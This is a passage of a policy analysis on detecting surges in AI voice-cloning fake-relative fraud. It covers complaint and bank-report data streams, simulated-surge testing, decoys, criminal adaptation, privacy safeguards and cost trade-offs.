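These inputs are all illustrative. The 5 per cent reporting rate is close to Anderson's estimate of 4.8 per cent, but that estimate includes complaints to local police and Better Business Bureaus. Less than 1 per cent of victims complained to a state or federal agency. At 1 per cent, the smallest surge would be about 7,600 victims. Some victims may also not report the fraud because they are embarrassed, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives as one reason for the lack of good data on AI-enabled fraud. The assumption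 that a quarter of complaints mention AI is not based on a survey.

The usual weekly count could also be well below 40. The FBI labelled 626 complaints of romance and fake-relative fraud as AI-related in 2025, or about 12 a week. If the usual count were 12 and reporting rates were the same, about 830 extra victims would be enough, because the normal variation would be smaller.

The next table compares other data streams. Its weekly counts are invented, and the 12 per cent is Anderson's estimate of the share of victims who complain to a bank, card company or other payment service.

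| Data stream | Usual weekly count | Share of victims who appear | Smallest surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that mention AI | 40 | 1.25% | 1,500 |
| All fake-relative complaints | 300 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Reports to banks with half of all customers | 200 | 6% | 700 |
| Reports to all banks | 400 | 12% | 500 |

Counting all fake-relative complaints makes the count noisier because it includes many scams without cloned voices, but it still improves detection because it captures four times as many victims of voice-cloning scams. Recruiting the second half of the banks doubles the share of victims counted. It also doubles the usual count, so the smallest detectable surge falls by only 29 per cent.

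A survey of 5,000 people would probably include no victims, because 1,500 victims among about 260 million US adults is only about six in a million. But many more people receive these calls than lose money. If 2 per cent of adults get one in a typical month, the survey would find about 100 of them, and a rise to 2.6 per cent would cross the three-standard-deviation threshold. That rise would mean about 1.5 million more people receiving calls. If one in 1,000 of them pays, there would be about 1,500 extra victims that month, or roughly 350 a week.

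The survey could therefore detect a slower surge than the complaints could, but only after the month had ended. It would miss a surge in which criminals made no more calls than usual but more people believed them.

### Testing with simulated victims

An agency can measure how well the system would work before relying on it, using the method that Colón-González and colleagues applied to outbreaks in England. For fraud, the steps would be:

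1. Collect two or three years of past complaints and bank reports, and reconstruct what staff would have known at the end of each week.
2. Invent a surge, such as 500 extra victims a week for eight weeks.
3. Estimate how many of these victims would complain, to whom and after how long, using a range of values for each.
4. Add the resulting reports to the real counts, starting the surge in a different week each time.
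5. Run the alarm rule, then record the detection time, the share of surges it missed and the number of false alarms in the original data.

The table shows what the test should find if reports arrive without delay and vary only by chance. It uses the invented figures from the previous table.

| Extra victims a week | AI-labelled complaints: alarm in first week | Within four weeks | All banks: alarm in first week | Within four weeks |
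|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 15% | 49% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 59% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1,500 | 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 79% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Real data would probably give worse results, and the difference would show how much news coverage, holidays and changes to forms matter. Reporting delays would also slow detection. Colón-González and colleagues assumed that 92 per cent of patients who seek care do so within two days of falling ill, but fraud victims may take weeks to report a loss. Suppose 40 per cent of bank reports arrive in the week of the loss, 30 per cent in the next week, 20 per cent in the third and 10 per cent in the fourth. A surge of 500 victims a week would then add 24, 42, 54 and 60 reports in its first four weeks, so the expected count would reach the threshold in week four instead of week one.

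The test must include long periods without a surge. Noufaily and colleagues added one short outbreak to each simulated series, and every method they tested had a positive predictive value of at least 97 per cent. They warn that this figure is of little use to users because they had fixed the number of outbreaks themselves. The average specificity is more informative. It ranged from 81 to 98 per cent, and three of the four EARS versions had the lowest values.

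The agency should set its pass marks before it sees the results. It might require the system to detect 80 per cent of surges of 1,000 victims a week within three weeks, with no more than four false alarms a year. If the system failed, the agency could add data or use the system only for tracking.

Simulated counts can't show whether analysts would recognise a new scam, so the agency should also test them on a past one. In December 2025 the FBI warned about criminals who used altered photos or videos as "proof" that they had kidnapped someone's relative. Analysts who didn't know which scam they were looking for could work through the earlier complaints week by week, and the agency could check whether they found it before the date of the FBI's warning. The system should then run for six months without issuing warnings, while staff record what they would have done.

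These tests can't establish how many victims complain, because the researchers must supply that number themselves. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their work on incident data, which describes patterns of reporting rather than the true rate of harm. The tests also can't show whether a warning would prevent losses.

### Looking for cases instead of waiting

Surveys, selected reporting sites and decoys produce data even if no victim complains. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating exposure to voice-clone fraud by combining survey answers about scam attempts with census figures for each age group. For early warning, a single question in a monthly survey would be much more useful than a long questionnaire every six years, the interval between the surveys Anderson used.

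Selected sites would collect better evidence from fewer people. The agency could recruit 50 bank branches and police departments, pay them for their time, and train their staff to ask every victim of a fake-relative scam the same questions and request any voicemails or recordings. If analysts judged 12 of 30 recordings to be synthetic, the estimated synthetic share would be 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 25 to 58 per cent. That range may be wrong for scams in general, since criminals who leave voicemails may differ from those who don't.

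Decoys work best for detecting cyberattacks. A decoy server is a computer with no ordinary users that researchers leave open to attack, so nearly any activity on it is suspicious. Suppose the developers of a widely used program release a fix for a serious flaw, and within days attackers use the flaw to break into a researcher's decoy servers. The break-ins would show that criminals could use the flaw and were trying to, which would be a good reason to install the fix quickly, but they could not show how many real websites the attackers had harmed.

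The equivalent for telephone fraud would be a set of decoy numbers that belong to nobody. These could capture audio of mass-dialled scams for analysts to examine. But a criminal who clones a particular grandson's voice will ring that grandson's family, not a decoy number. Researchers could invent a family for a decoy number, with social-media profiles and voice clips, but this would mean deceiving platforms and perhaps innocent callers. The agency would also need legal advice on recording calls.

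### Criminals adapt, and AI is hard to confirm

Criminals who know what the agency is watching may change their methods, for example by working more slowly. If one group harms 4,000 people over eight weeks instead of two, the chance that AI-labelled complaints would raise an alarm falls from about 96 per cent to about 28 per cent, under the earlier assumptions.

The best reply is that the system would watch things that are hard for criminals to change. They can easily switch software, but they still need a story that frightens people and a way to collect money. Many independent groups run these scams, so no single group can keep the national total below a threshold. The bank reports in the example would still have a more than 99 per cent chance of raising an alarm over the eight weeks.

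The reply is weaker if criminals move payments away from banks. The FBI says Americans reported losing $389 million through cryptocurrency kiosks in 2025, 58 per cent more than in 2024. People aged 60 or over reported at least $257 million of those losses. A bank may see only a cash withdrawal, and a criminal can tell the victim to lie about its purpose. The agency would also need reports from kiosk operators, and later from any other service criminals moved to.

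Another objection is that a surveillance system for AI fraud makes little sense if nobody can tell whether a case involved AI. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) concludes that even trained people are barely better than chance at recognising short clips of cloned voices. Hesitations don't show that a caller is human either, since they can be written into a synthetic voice's script. The test script for a fake bank call in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in phone scams, includes an "uh" and an "um".

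Most of the responses work whether or not the caller used AI. Hanging up and calling the relative protects people from an actor as well as from a cloned voice, and a bank can question a suspicious payment either way. But the agency needs to know whether AI was involved before it asks a voice-cloning company to investigate its customers or judges whether a law on cloned voices has worked. The recordings from selected sites might provide a rough estimate of how often callers use cloned voices. Without them, the agency should call the system a warning service for fake-relative fraud, because a rise in its counts would not be evidence that AI fraud had increased.

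### Privacy and cost

A database of fraud victims would be dangerous if it leaked, because criminals target the same people again. The agency can avoid creating one by asking banks for weekly counts and leaving names, account numbers and recordings with the banks. If a count rose, an analyst could ask the bank to contact a few of the customers.

This protection makes some surges harder to find. Suppose 60 extra reports are spread evenly over 50 states and four age groups. Most of the 200 combinations would have one extra report or none, and a privacy rule that hid every count below five could conceal most of the table. Banks could instead supply a national total and separate tables for states and age groups, but analysts might then miss a scam aimed at older people in one state. Counts also leave out the wording of complaints, which analysts need to recognise a new story. Removing duplicates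 is difficult too, because it requires a way to tell when two organisations are describing the same victim. No arrangement solves all of these problems, so the agency would have to limit who can read the text and delete it on a fixed date.

The money might also do more good in prevention. If the system cost $2 million a year and the average victim lost $5,000, it would have to prevent 400 losses a year to pay for itself. If a surge added 1,500 victims a week for four weeks, and a warning after two weeks prevented a tenth of the remaining losses, the system would prevent 300 losses. It would therefore justify its cost only in years with at least two such surges. For the same $2 million, banks could make 100,000 calls to customers at $20 each and break even if one call in 250 prevented a loss. The comparison depends on success rates that nobody seems to have measured for this kind of fraud.

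The best argument for doing both surveillance and prevention is that they can share the same data. In the FBI's Operation Level Up, agents used complaints to find people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams. They notified 3,780 victims in 2025, of whom 78 per cent had not realised they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that this saved the victims $226 million, though the figure depends on how much they would otherwise have paid. The method works better for scams that last for weeks than for fake emergencies, which may be over before anyone files a complaint.

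The cost objection is strongest against building new infrastructure before testing existing data. The FBI and FTC already hold years of complaints, and a small team could run the simulated-surge tests on them without recruiting any banks. If even the larger surges went undetected, the agency could spend the rest of the money on payment checks and calls to customers.
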